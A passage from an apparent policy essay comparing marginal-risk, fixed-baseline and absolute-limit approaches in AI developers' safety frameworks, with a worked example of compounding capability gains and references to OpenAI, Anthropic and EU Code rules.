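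Danger can rise much faster than capability. Model B from the twenty-step example fails at 25% of steps. If each of five new releases cuts the failure rate by a fifth, the last one fails at about 8% of steps. With one attempt per step, the chance of finishing the whole project rises from 0.3% to 18%, a 57-fold increase. But no single release adds more than seven percentage points, so a rule that compared each release with the previous one and ignored increases below ten points would never apply.

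OpenAI's clause gives some protection against a similar decline in safeguards. Two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other, since each would have to stay more protective than the other. But a third company without such a clause could release a series of models with weaker and weaker safeguards, and both could weaken their own in response, though not as far. OpenAI would have to judge each time that overall risk had not meaningfully increased. The clause doesn't specify whether OpenAI should compare the new risk with the risk just before the latest change or before the first one.

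Defenders of marginal risk can correctly point out that a company doesn't lower the baseline by refusing to release a model when others already have one nearly as good. This is a good reason for a single company to consider marginal risk when it decides what to release, but a much weaker reason for a government, which can influence many companies, to use the same measure.

### Fixed baselines and absolute limits

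One remedy is to compare every new model with the tools of one fixed year. OpenAI's definition of High uses 2021, and Anthropic used 2023 for Opus 4. In the table, a fixed baseline would show the fifth release as a 149% increase rather than a 20% one. OpenAI's framework uses a fixed baseline to rate a model and a moving one to decide which safeguards that rating requires.

Fixed baselines become harder to use as they age. Testers find it harder to keep AI out of the comparison group, and participants may have learned from chatbots before the study. Eventually, almost every new model will provide large uplift over the old tools, so the comparison will no longer distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. A fixed baseline can also overstate danger when defences have improved, as they have against Log4Shell.

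Another option is to cap the total increase since a fixed date. With a cap of 50% in the example above, the second release would pass and the third would not. This would stop the steady rise, but only the third developer would have to hold back its release, although it had added no more in percentage terms than either of the first two. Without a regulator to enforce the cap, that developer would also have a strong incentive to dispute the measurements.

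An absolute limit, such as OpenAI's Critical threshold in cyber, avoids the comparison because a rival's ability to reach it doesn't change a model's rating. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited early evidence that Astra might reach this level as one reason for strengthening its monitoring, alignment and containment work. The rating then required stronger safeguards.

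The EU's Code also has requirements that don't depend on comparisons with other models. Signatories must define measurable levels of capability for each of the main risks, explain which safeguards each level requires, and release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The reference-model rule reduces the amount of checking required, but it doesn't allow signatories to release a model with unacceptable risks.

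The weakness of these limits is that developers mostly write their own. Anthropic changed its definition of CB-2 shortly before it rated Mythos 5, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework as Astra reached Critical. The Code requires signatories to justify their levels and to include at least one that the model hasn't reached, but a company can meet the second requirement by adding a higher level. An absolute limit also can't undo a rival's release of an equally dangerous open-weight model.

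A reasonable compromise is to use an absolute limit to decide whether a model needs strong safeguards, and marginal risk to decide which requests those safeguards should block. Anthropic's cyber policy resembles this. It blocks help with ransomware and other malware whether or not rival models would provide it, but is more lenient about finding vulnerabilities when other tools can also find them.

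Developers could make such decisions easier to check by adding one more group to their human trials. One group would use the tools available in a fixed year, another would use the best current rival models, and a third would use those models and the new one. Comparing the second and third groups would give an estimate of marginal risk, and comparing the first and second would show how far the baseline had risen.
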